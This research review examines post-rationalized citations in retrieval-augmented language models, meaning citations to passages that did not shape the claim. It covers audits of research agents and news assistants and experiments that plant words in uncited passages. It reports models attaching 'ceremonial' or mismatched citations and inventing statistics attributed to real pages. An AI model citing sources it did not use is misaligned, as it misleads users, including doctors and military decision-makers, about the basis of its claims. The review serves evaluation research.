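# Post-rationalized citations in language-model answers, intelligence summaries and target nominations

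## What a citation in a retrieval-augmented answer claims

A post-rationalized citation is a reference that a language model attaches to a statement it produced without drawing on the cited source. Language models are programs that learn from large collections of text and write by predicting one word, or piece of a word, after another. The facts a model picks up in training, which it can state without being given a document, form its parametric memory. That memory is unreliable, so developers often give a model documents and have it cite them, hoping that readers can then check the answer. Such a citation fails in an obvious way when the document does not support the statement. It can also fail when the document supports the statement but had no part in producing it, and readers cannot detect this from the text.

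The problem matters wherever people act on sourced text. An intelligence summary condenses many reports for a commander or policymaker. A target nomination is a request for a commander to approve an attack on a person, place or object, with the reasons and sources. Researchers have measured post-rationalized citations in question-answering systems. Nobody appears to have published such a measurement for a targeting system, so conclusions about military use are inferences from civilian experiments.

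### From a question to a cited answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) has two stages. A search step fetches documents that match the user's question, and a language model then writes an answer with the question and those documents as its input. The documents do not permanently change the model.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) describe one such system in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. They took 1,444 real user questions that Wikipedia pages can answer. They split Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and put the page's title at the start of each passage. For every question, a keyword-matching formula called BM25 picked 30 passages, a neural ranking model reordered them, and the top five went to the language model with the question. That model was Command-R+, which the company Cohere had trained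 specifically to answer from documents. It first predicts which passages are relevant, then predicts which ones to cite, writes an answer without citations, and finally writes the answer again with numbered citation markers. The finished answers averaged 2.4 sentences and about five citations.

Command-R+ did not always cite exactly the passages it had picked for citing. It cited all of them in 820 answers and only some of them in 522, and in 12 it cited passages it had not picked. Wallat and colleagues take this mismatch as a reason to doubt the citation markers. The mismatch alone is weak evidence, since careful human writers also drop references between draft and final version.

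Many systems skip the intermediate steps and simply instruct the model to cite. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a one-sentence document such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and asked it for the capital of Uganda. They instructed the model to use and cite the document if it was relevant, to answer from its own knowledge without a citation if it was not, and never to cite the document for information it did not get from there. The last rule concerns where the information came from, so a model can break it even when the cited document supports every claim in the answer.

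### Support and use

A reader who sees "[1]" after a sentence will usually conclude that passage 1 supports the sentence and that the sentence came from passage 1. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the passage supports the sentence, and faithful if the sentence also came from the passage. Some earlier papers call correctness "answer faithfulness", which makes the literature easy to misread. Van Dort and Heuss give the example of a medical system asked about a drug interaction. If the model recalls the answer from training and then cites a document that happens to confirm it, the citation is correct but unfaithful.

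The formal definition starts from a set *A* of retrieved passages, a statement *s* that carries a citation marker, and the claim *c* that the statement expresses. A citation of passage *a* for statement *s* is faithful if three conditions hold:

- *a* belongs to *A*, so the search step really did fetch it;
- *a* supports *c*;
- *a* causally affected *c*.

An invented reference fails the retrieval condition. This is the easiest failure to catch. Wallat and colleagues never saw Command-R+ cite anything but the five passages it received. Researchers commonly test the support condition with an entailment check, in which a second model judges whether the passage implies the claim. No comparably simple check exists for causal effect.

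Separating *s* from *c* matters because citation markers are often attached to very short stretches of text, with a median of four tokens in the Command-R+ answers. In an answer about penguins, the marker may be attached to the single word "tallest", while the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. Many passages contain that word without supporting the claim. The group's preprint, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), applied the conditions to the statement itself, and the published version changed this to the claim.

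A citation can meet all three conditions in the definition even if the answer is false, as when the model copies a false sentence from a retrieved passage.

### The capital of Germany

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the definition with a question that any current model can answer from memory, which is what the capital of Germany is. The model answers "Berlin" and cites two documents. Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and Document 2 contains "Berlin has the best night-life". The model could have arrived at these citations in three different ways, and a figure in the same paper adds a fourth, in which the model draws on related material that does not contain the answer.

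| Cited passage | Where the answer came from | Supports the claim | Shaped the claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital | The passage | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Berlin is the capital | Memory; the model then found a passage that agrees | Yes | No | Correct but post-rationalized |
| Berlin has the best night-life | Memory; the model then found a passage containing "Berlin" | No | No | Wrong and post-rationalized |
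| Related material, such as a passage on Bonn's loss of capital status | Partly the passage | No | Yes | Used, but no support for the claim |

Anyone who opens the night-life document will see that citing it was a mistake. But the two histories behind the citation of document 1 produce the same answer with the same marker. The source supports the answer in both cases, so neither a careful reader nor an entailment check can tell them apart from the output. An investigator who wants to distinguish them has to change the input and see how the output changes, or look inside the model.

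Researchers disagree about which of these cases count as post-rationalized. Wallat and colleagues use the term whenever the model answered from memory and then looked for a passage to match, so the night-life citation counts. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, reserve it for citations that are correct but not faithful, because a check of support cannot catch them. Rates reported under the two definitions are therefore not directly comparable. From here on, this report uses the wider definition, which covers any citation to a passage that did not shape the claim.

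### What it means for a passage to cause a claim

An older pair of terms helps define the causal condition more exactly. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, observed that one research community used "attribution" to mean identifying sources that support an output (corroborative attribution), while another used it to mean identifying sources that caused the output (contributive attribution).

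Corroboration is a relation between two texts. A source corroborates a claim if it contains the same words, or a valid paraphrase, or something from which the claim follows, depending on how strict one wants to be. The model drops out of the picture entirely: if a different model had written the same sentence, the same sources would corroborate it. Contribution belongs to a particular model, and Worledge and colleagues define it by a counterfactual. Let *z* be the claim, *s* now a source, and *y′* the output the model would have given without that source. In the version that compares outputs,

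contribution(*z*, *s*) = 1 if *y′* does not corroborate *z*, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. A source contributed to that answer if the model would have answered only "at least 3,000 kilometres" without it, because the vaguer answer does not support the precise one. If the model would still have answered "3,475,000 metres", the source did not contribute, since that is the same distance in different units.

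In the main definition, *s* is a training document, and "without that source" means a model trained without it. An appendix extends the idea to documents in the model's input by asking what the output would be if the document were absent. Retrieval-augmented generation requires this extension, and Abbas and colleagues adopt the two terms for retrieved passages.

The counterfactual test does not distinguish a passage the model ignored from one it used but did not need. In the Berlin example, a model that learned the capital of Germany in training will still answer "Berlin" when document 1 is removed. By this test the document contributed nothing, even if the model did read the answer from it on the original run. The same problem arises when two retrieved passages contain the same fact, because removing either one leaves the answer unchanged and so neither gets credit.

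Wallat and colleagues propose that if someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, a model that cites faithfully should either change its statement or reach the same statement another way, such as from other evidence or its own memory. An unchanged answer is therefore compatible with an originally faithful citation, and they judged that a direct test would require a better view of the model's internals than current techniques give. They also propose that adding irrelevant documents should not change the citations if the answer stays the same, which is easier to test. They did this by planting words from an answer in passages that did not support it, and the model cited up to 57% of the doctored passages.

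### How the citation gets into the answer

Whether the causal condition can hold at all depends on when the system chooses its citations.

In the simplest design, the model answers without documents, and a search step then looks for support. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) built a version of this in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. The model answered from memory, and for each statement the system cited the best match among the top 100 retrieved passages. Because the system chose each passage after the model wrote the statement, the passage cannot have caused the statement. Every such citation is therefore post-rationalized, even if it is correct.

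In a second design, the model reads retrieved documents before it writes, but a separate search still adds the citations afterwards. A retrieved document may well have shaped the answer, but the later search doesn't take that into account, so it finds the right document only by luck or resemblance. Wallat and colleagues describe the citations in both designs as "unfaithful to the model by design". Abbas and colleagues similarly argue that when a system picks citations to fit a finished answer, agreement between the two is built in, so checking for it reveals little about the answer's origin.

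This verdict applies only to citations found by searching for text that resembles the answer. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes methods that also add citations after the answer but find them by analysing the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes on the way from input to output) or its attention patterns (how heavily it weights each earlier word). These methods at least examine the process that produced the sentence.

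In the remaining design, inline citation, the model has the passages in its input and writes the markers as it writes the answer. The passages could have caused the claims, and the citations may be faithful. But the model predicts markers as it predicts other text, and it can predict them well without having used the passage. To find what drives that prediction, Van Dort and Heuss ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, copied internal activity from one run into the other, and measured whether the model favoured opening a citation bracket or ending the sentence. Copying the activity at the word "Uganda" in the question, where the wording was identical in both runs, was enough to restore or break the citation. The activity at the answer word was not among the strongest influences. They conclude that the model cites largely because a name in the question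 matches a name in the document, and that this process may run in parallel with answering. They tested one 8-billion-parameter model with one short document at a time. They did not trace how the model produces the answer, so the separation of the two processes is still a conjecture.

According to the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), 58% of published approaches that rely on external evidence retrieve it before writing, and 18% retrieve it afterwards. However, in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared inline citing with citing after a draft and recommended the latter as the default for high-stakes work. Human raters found every claim properly backed in 78% of the outputs cited after drafting, against 69% for inline citing. Citing after drafting also supplied more of the citations that the test sets called for. The study did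 not measure whether the cited passages played any part in the answers. A hospital that followed the recommendation might well get better-supported answers, but it would be using the kind of system that Wallat and colleagues rank as most prone to post-rationalization.

The two standards conflict again over claims a model makes from memory. Wallat and colleagues argue that such a claim should carry no citation, or should name "model memory" as its source. A developer who scores systems by how many statements carry a supporting citation will penalize a system for doing either, even though both are honest.

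## Audits of whether cited documents support the claims

Citation audits test whether the cited documents support a claim, not whether those documents led to it. An auditor divides an answer into claims, matches each claim to its citations, opens the cited documents and judges whether they support it. People can do this for short answers, but deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report, produce too many citations for people to judge them all. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports an average of 113 web addresses per question from one of Google's agents. Most recent audits therefore use a second language model as the judge, and people check a sample of its verdicts.

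### Precision and recall

The standard measures are citation recall and citation precision. Recall is the share of all claims needing a source that are supported by their cited documents, and precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.

Suppose an answer makes ten claims that need a source. Two have no citation, six have one each, and two have two each, for ten citations in all. The auditor reads the cited documents and finds that four of the six single citations support their claims. Of the two claims with two citations, one is supported by both documents, and the other is supported by one document while the second is about something else. So six of the ten claims are supported, and seven of the ten citations support their claims.

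| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | 6 of 10 claims | 60% |
| Citation precision | 7 of 10 citations | 70% |
| Support among cited claims | 6 of 8 cited claims | 75% |
| Answers with every claim supported | 0 of 1 answer | 0% |

Deleting citations improves some of these figures. If the system dropped the citations from its two wrongly cited claims, precision would rise to 7 out of 8 and support among cited claims to 6 out of 6, while recall would stay at 60%. Readers would benefit somewhat, since an uncited claim misleads them less than one with a bad reference, but the answer would contain no more supported claims than before.

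The measured rate of support depends a good deal on whether uncited claims are counted. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, had a language model extract single factual claims from agents' reports and compare each one with the text of the pages cited for it. In first drafts by four agents, the pages supported between 63.4% and 82.6% of the cited claims, depending on the agent and the set of questions, but only 28.8% to 64.8% of all claims. On one set, OpenAI's agent scored 80.3% by the first measure and 41.4% by the second, which suggests that about half its claims carried no citation. Chen and colleagues call the first measure "citation faithfulness", but it measures correctness in Wallat and colleagues' sense.

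### Search engines and research agents

In an early audit of commercial products, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang examined Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. According to Rao and colleagues, the audit found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, although the answers scored 4.5 out of 5 for perceived usefulness.

Rao and colleagues also collect figures for deep research agents. On DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English, citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94% across systems. On DRACO, a 2026 benchmark, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites another audit, DeepTRACE, which found citation accuracy of 40% to 80%.

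*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, tested 14 models, including the leading commercial models of early 2026, on 130 research questions. A conventional program extracted each sentence of the finished reports with its citations, applying a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. The program then fetched the cited pages and gave each pair of sentence and page one point if the link worked, one if the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and one if the page supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. A language model judged topic and facts. It withheld the last point if the page contradicted the sentence, if the fact was missing from the page, or if its judgment was uncertain.

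Claude Opus 4.5 did best. Its links worked 98.7% of the time, 95.7% of its citations were on topic, and 76.8% passed the factual check. GPT-5.4's figures were 100%, 93.7% and 47.7%. Someone who clicks on GPT-5.4's links and glances at the pages will find little wrong, even though more than half of the citations fail the factual check. GPT-5 Mini had the lowest factual score among the commercial models, at 38.9%.

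The open models' scores need more careful interpretation. Pixtral Large scored 51.4% on the factual check, slightly above GPT-5.4, but it produced a report with valid citations for only one question in six. Its score covers only those reports, while GPT-5.4's covers every question.

Rasheed and colleagues offer an explanation for why some pages are on topic but don't support the claim. Search systems commonly convert texts into lists of numbers and retrieve those closest to the query. A search for "Treatment X reduces symptom Y" will return papers that mention both, whether they show that the treatment works, show that it doesn't, or study something else about it. Their example is ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that planned correct syntheses but credited the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials. This plausibly explains how such pages reach the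 model, but not why a model with the page's text in its input still cites it, and the paper reports no experiment on that.

### More searching and more drafts

Onweller and colleagues capped the number of tool calls (searches and similar actions) that two models could make, to test whether an agent that searches longer cites better.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, factual check passed | Claude Opus 4.6, factual check passed |
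|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall from 2 calls to 150 was 42 percentage points (written as "42%" in the paper). Rates of working links and topical relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model with more sources in its input tracks less reliably which fact came from which source.

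The decline is probably real, since both models show it at nearly every step, but its size is uncertain. The starting rates of 78.6% and 80.0% may rest on very few citations, since 11 passes out of 14 would give the first and 4 out of 5 the second. The experiment also does not isolate overload as the cause. An agent that has searched more may make more specific claims, which are easier to get wrong. If its passages also grow longer, the rule that applies a citation to earlier sentences will test more sentences against a page that the model may have cited only for the last one.

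Revising a report can also weaken the support for its cited claims. Chen and colleagues sent the agents' reports back with feedback and audited the second versions. When the feedback concerned only formatting, such as a request for bullet points, the share of cited claims supported by their sources fell by 9 to 20 points in reports from OpenAI's agent. When the instruction was to reflect on the report and revise it, the share for Perplexity's agent dropped from above 70% to below 17% on all three question sets. The share for DR Tulu, an open system, never changed by more than six points. A user who audits a first draft and then asks for a tidier version can't assume that the audit's result applies to the new version.

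### Errors passed between agents

Deep research systems often divide work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher uses the condensed material to write notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. An audit of the finished report can identify a bad citation but not which agent introduced the error.

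Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, therefore judged each agent's sentences against the material that the agent itself had received. They distinguish four faults:

- hallucination, where the agent's input does not fully support the sentence;
- reliance on uncited input, where the support is there but came without a citation;
- uncited output, where the agent had a cited source and left the citation out;
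- insufficient citations, where it passed on only some of the citations the sentence needs.

They applied this to three open-source systems that led the DeepResearch Bench ranking in May 2026, with 20 questions each. Citation recall in the final reports was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

Agents rarely made mistakes when condensing a single document. AI-Q's searcher made mistakes in 3.8% of the snippets it copied from pages, and MS-Agent made them in 0.9% of its one-document summaries. The rate was 62.0% when AI-Q's searcher summarized all the documents found for a query at once, and 70.8% for the researcher's notes. The main risk seems to come from merging sources. Model strength also matters, since TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, made mistakes in 14.9% of its one-document summaries.

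AI-Q's orchestrator had a mistake rate of 30.9%, lower than its researcher's, yet Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports to the orchestrator. This is partly because many of the researcher's bad notes never reached the reports. The tracing method also raises the orchestrator's share, because it works backwards from the final report and stops at the first agent whose sentence isn't supported by that agent's input. If the orchestrator mishandles a note that was already wrong, the method attributes the error entirely to the orchestrator.

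The systems made different kinds of errors. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and the rest were lost or incomplete citations. Almost all the errors made by MS-Agent's orchestrator were citation errors. Some of its references gave only the numbers of internal notes, which readers cannot use even when the note is based on a good source. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. Typically, the orchestrator made up an exact statistic and cited a page that did not contain it. TrajectoryKit still scored about as well as MS-Agent for overall report quality.

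Errors that start early are harder to catch from inside the system. In one case a searcher invented a claim, and the researcher and the orchestrator both repeated it accurately. If the orchestrator had checked its report against the researcher's notes, the two would have matched.

Hirsch and colleagues tested two fixes for AI-Q on 50 questions. In one, they gave the orchestrator copied snippets instead of the researcher's notes. In the other, they told it not to use information without a citation. Each change raised recall from 64.5% to just under 70%. The standard error on each figure is three to four points, so the results are encouraging but not conclusive.

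### News answers judged by journalists

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a large audit that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers. On sourcing, they judged whether the source the assistant gave supported the claims in the answer.

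The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. Gemini accounted for much of this, with problems in 72% of its answers, against 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. These figures are not rates of unsupported claims, because the journalists rated whole answers and also counted those that gave no sources or described them in a way nobody could check. Both faults occurred mainly in Gemini's answers. The questions also asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which added another way to fail, and several wrongly replied that the broadcaster had nothing on the subject. The models tested are now more than a year old.

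Perplexity told the German broadcaster ARD that its news programme *Tagesschau* describes Viktor Orbán's rule as "authoritarian and illiberal", but the cited *Tagesschau* page contains no such description. ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF a detailed account of Chinese exports with many figures that appeared in neither of its two sources. Perplexity's answer to a question from Belgium's VRT about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico listed nine VRT pages but referred to only three. The other six included articles about first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak in 2012. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations", added to give an impression of thorough research.

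### Real evidence about the wrong drug

A citation can pass many automated audits and still mislead the user about what they asked. In *Deceptive Grounding*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) describe medical systems that answer a question about one drug with clinical evidence about another. The cited document is real and contains that evidence.

A judge who sees only a sentence and the paper it cites can pass a citation that does not support the answer's claim. Suppose a doctor asks about drug X, and one sentence of the answer reads "A phase 3 trial found a response rate of 41%", with a citation. The cited paper does report a phase 3 trial with that response rate, but the trial tested drug Y. To catch the error, the judge must first restore what the sentence leaves out, which is that the claim is about drug X. The published definition of a faithful citation depends on this difference between a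 statement and the claim it expresses.

Caruzzo and colleagues at the medical AI company Lunit tested 13 models on questions built to provoke the error. Under the hardest conditions, the models made the error in between 8% and 87% of cases, depending on the model. Models with extra training on medical text were no safer and had error rates as high as 86.7%. When the researchers removed drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents, the error disappeared, but the models invented evidence instead.

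The rate was much lower in a deployed system, where 7.8% of answers across 740 drug-disease pairs had the fault. It rose to 13.6% for recently approved drugs, possibly because less has been written about a new drug, so a search is more likely to return papers about older, related drugs. The remedy is to check whether the evidence in each citation concerns the drug in the question. In the group's tests, this check found 98.7% of the cases, and 97.0% of its alarms were correct.

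### Why the rates differ

Several of these audits drew questions from DeepResearch Bench, yet their results hardly overlap. Rao and colleagues quote 78% to 94% for the benchmark's own citation accuracy, Onweller and colleagues found 39% to 77% for commercial models, and Hirsch and colleagues found 7% to 59%. Differences between the systems explain some of the spread, but the choice of measure can produce a large gap even for a single system. On the same 50 questions, the unmodified AI-Q had a citation precision of 87.6% and a recall of 64.5%.

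The choice of questions also affects the results. AI-Q's recall was 58.7% on the 20 questions used for tracing errors and 64.5% on the 50 used for testing repairs. The medical figures show how much difficulty matters, since the 87% comes from questions designed to cause failure and the 7.8% from a working system. The EBU study counts whole answers, so one serious fault marks an answer down regardless of how many good citations it has.

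Audits also differ in how they treat missing pages. Rao and colleagues found that between 5% and 18% of cited addresses did not open, some because the page no longer existed and others because the model had invented the address. They point out that an audit that assumes every source opens will overestimate reliability. Onweller and colleagues scored dead links separately and fetched the pages again after the report was written, so a citation that was good when written could fail because the page had since changed. Hirsch and colleagues avoided this by judging citations against the text the system saved when it searched.

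The model judge used by Hirsch and colleagues chose the same label as the human annotators for 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators' agreement with one another was 0.71, and the judge's agreement with their final verdict was 0.62. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. Errors by such a judge could easily produce a difference of a few points between two systems, but not a gap as wide as the one between the share of links that work and the share of facts that are supported.

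### Support without use

All these audits compare an answer with its cited documents, so they cannot show whether a model got "Berlin" from the passage it cites or from its training. A better judge or a larger sample would not help. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, audits of correctness alone miss unfaithful citations.

An audit can provide circumstantial evidence of where a claim came from. If an exact statistic appears nowhere on the cited page, the model didn't copy it from there, although it may have garbled something it read there. If an answer correctly reports an event from after the model's training ended, the information almost certainly came from a retrieved document, though not necessarily the one cited. For older facts, it could also have come from the model's memory.

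The tracing by Hirsch and colleagues comes closest to following information through a system, but it has the same limit. For each sentence, their judge looks for supporting text in the agent's input, and the method treats that text as what the agent relied on. If an orchestrator wrote a fact from memory, the method would find no error as long as one of the orchestrator's notes happened to contain the same fact with a citation and the sentence carried that citation too.

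## Experiments that plant words in an uncited document

In the planting test, an experimenter copies a few words of the model's answer into a passage that the answer did not cite, and runs the model again. The passage still doesn't support the claim, so if the model now cites it, the copied words are the likely cause.

In one example from *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, five retrieved passages and asked it who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited passage 1, an extract from Ledger's Wikipedia article that mentions he played the part. Passage 4, a plot summary of the Batman cartoon *Christmas with the Joker*, mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage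 4 and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in its input, unchanged.

### The original test

Wallat and colleagues devised the test for Command-R+, using the system and questions described earlier. The questions belong to a public collection called Natural Questions. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question with citations.
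2. The experimenters take a short stretch of the answer that carries a citation marker and append it to a passage that the model did not cite for it.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in its input.
4. If the same stretch of text appears in the new answer, the experimenters check whether the model cites the altered passage for it.

They altered three kinds of passage. Random passages came from a search for a different question. Relevant but uncited passages were ones Command-R+ had marked as relevant in its first stage but did not cite. The rest were passages the answer already cited for a different statement.

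| Altered passage | Cases | Same statement reappeared | Altered passage cited | Share of reappearances | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| Cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

In one case from the random group, the question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. Command-R+ answered "Carl Weathers" and cited passages 1 and 2. The experimenters then added the actor's name to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and supplied the altered text as a sixth passage. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage as well as passages 1 and 2. In the Heath Ledger case, by contrast, it replaced the old citation with the new one.

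### What the 57% counts

People often repeat this result as a finding that 57% of citations are unfaithful, and the papers' abstracts encourage that reading. The abstract of the 2024 preprint by Wallat and colleagues reports a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations", and the published abstract makes the same claim in slightly different words. The published conclusion is more accurate because it gives 57% as a share of the insertions.

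The difference matters because nobody pastes a model's answer into its documents in ordinary use. The experiment measures how often Command-R+ responds to a particular manipulation, not how many of the model's normal citations point to passages it didn't use, and there is no obvious way to calculate one from the other. Abbas and colleagues make this point to explain why their own rates are so much lower. They say the upper end of the range comes from a condition designed to provoke the behaviour, not to estimate how common it is.

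The figure also comes from the most responsive of the three groups, and only from cases in which the earlier statement reappeared. Wallat and colleagues reasonably left out the rest because they could not compare the citations of a statement that was no longer there. But if the model cited the altered passage in none of the 226 cases they left out, the rate would be 39%. They tested one model, in a compressed form that fits on one graphics processor, on one set of questions. The test also casts doubt on only one of the three citations in the Carl Weathers answer, and the other two may have been perfectly faithful.

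The version published in July 2025 left all these rates unchanged and added a check on the altered passages. If an altered passage contained the whole claim, citing it might be legitimate. So Wallat and colleagues took the cases in which the model had cited the altered passage, gave the model that passage alone, and asked the question again. The model repeated the original statement in 14% to 21% of cases. When they gave it only the passages it had originally cited, it repeated the statement in roughly 30% to 40%. They conclude that most of the altered passages did not contain the claim.

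That conclusion seems right, but both results surprised Wallat and colleagues, who had expected almost nothing from the altered passages and much more from the original ones. More than half the time, Command-R+ did not repeat its statement even when given the passages it had cited for it. Either its answers vary a lot whenever the input changes, or some of the statements did not come from the passages originally cited. Wallat and colleagues mention both possibilities, but the experiment can't distinguish between them.

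### A control without planted words

A model might cite an altered passage for some reason other than the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore ran the same inputs without those words and subtracted:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | words not planted)

They made several other changes to the test. Their prompt told the model to end every sentence with exactly one citation, and they discarded answers that broke the rule. They always planted the four consecutive words with the most characters. To score a new answer, they found the sentence that most resembled the original one and checked what it cited. They counted every case, whether or not the planted words reappeared. In runs with nothing planted, the chosen words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers anyway, because the model tended to write the same thing twice.

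For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate is zero by design. The models always picked the most probable next token, so the same input always produced the same answer. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and the original answer did not cite that passage for that claim. For random passages, the control rate had to be measured, because swapping one passage for another already changes the input. Without planted words, the models cited the random passage in 17 of 7,625 cases.

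Khan and Bhuyan used four sets of questions. The first three in the table below draw on Wikipedia, and RAGTruth draws on other web pages.

| Question set | Relevant but uncited passage cited after planting | Attributable rate | 95% confidence interval | Attributable rate, random passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4% to 17.8% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2% to 12.0% | 4.4% |
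| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8% to 18.2% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8% to 3.9% | 2.1% |

The effect is clearly real on all four sets, but its size varies fivefold. RAGTruth differs from the others in its source texts and its longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference matters. They sensibly warn against treating a rate measured on one collection of documents as a property of a model.

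Khan and Bhuyan are less careful in their abstract, where they write that roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions is unfaithful. This treats a response to planted words as a rate for ordinary citations, the same mistake people make with the 57%. "One in seven" also fits only two of the three Wikipedia sets. The three together give 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. Their pooled rate of 10.7% for all four sets, which they label exploratory, does not match the counts either, which add up to 170 of 1,987, or 8.6%.

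The control is most useful for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. When an experimenter plants words in such a passage, the model cites it somewhere in the new answer in 79% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset. These high rates are not evidence of post-rationalization, because the experimenter chose the passages that the model had already cited. On Natural Questions, for example, the model cited the altered passage in 58 of 69 cases, but without planted words the count is 69 of 69. Planting words lowered the rate by 16 percentage points on this dataset and by 10 to 21 points across all four, presumably because any edit changes some answers. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence whose words they had planted, the attributable rate was between 10.6% and 19.7%, although only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

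This does not explain the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for the same kind of passage, because they too counted only citations attached to the planted statement. On questions from Natural Questions, Command-R+ and Qwen had similar rates with random passages (12% and 10.8%), but very different rates with relevant but uncited passages (57% and 14.0%).

One likely reason is the citation format, which let Command-R+ cite several passages for one statement. It cited three on average, so it could add the altered passage without dropping another, while Qwen had to replace its original citation. Another possibility is that a relevant passage that narrowly missed a citation in the first answer would sometimes have been cited in a second run even without the planted words. Wallat and colleagues describe the generated text as unstable, and they had no runs without planted words for comparison.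 Such runs on Command-R+ would show how much of the 57% the planting caused.

### Surface wording and the origin of the answer

The planting test shows that citation markers partly follow surface wording. In the Heath Ledger case, the only change to passage 4 was four words at the end, yet they outweighed a passage that answers the question. This fits van Dort and Heuss's finding that matching names played a large part in triggering citations inside another model.

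The test can't show whether the model answered from memory, as Wallat and colleagues suspect, or read one passage and cited another. Qwen may well have read Ledger's name in passage 1 and then, when writing the marker, picked the passage whose wording was closest to the sentence. The new citation is still post-rationalized in the wider sense, because the model had already given the same answer before the words were in passage 4.

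Their 2025 check even counts slightly against the idea that most of these answers came from memory. A model that knows an answer from training should be able to give it regardless of which passages it is shown. Yet with only the altered passage, Command-R+ reproduced its own statement at most about a fifth of the time. This is weak evidence, because its developers trained it to answer from documents, and it may hold back an answer it knows when the documents don't contain it. It may also have given the same answer in different words.

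Khan and Bhuyan raise another objection to their own test. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and a passage with the planted words does contain part of the claim, so the model could be following instructions when it cites that passage. This objection is more convincing in some cases than in others. A text about the Joker that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" comes close to stating the answer, but an actor's name at the end of a passage about Nixon gives no information about *Rocky*. Checking a sample of cases by hand would show how often each reading applies, but Khan and Bhuyan have not done that. They also always planted the words at the end of the passage, so part of the effect could arise because the model generally favours text in that position.

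The citations that did not move are not necessarily faithful either. A model could answer from memory, compare the passages by meaning and cite the one that best supports its answer. Planted words would not change its citations, which would be correct but all post-rationalized. The 14.0% is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of post-rationalized citations. Testing whether the answer itself depends on the passages requires changing the facts in them, as Abbas and colleagues did, and rates from that kind of experiment measure something different from the 14.0%.

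### Search agents trained on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan mainly wanted to find out whether a popular training method changes how models cite. Search agents are models that decide what to look up before they answer. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model tries each question many times, a program compares its final answers with a known correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Such training could improve citations as a side effect, if an agent that learns to rely on its documents also learns to keep track of them.

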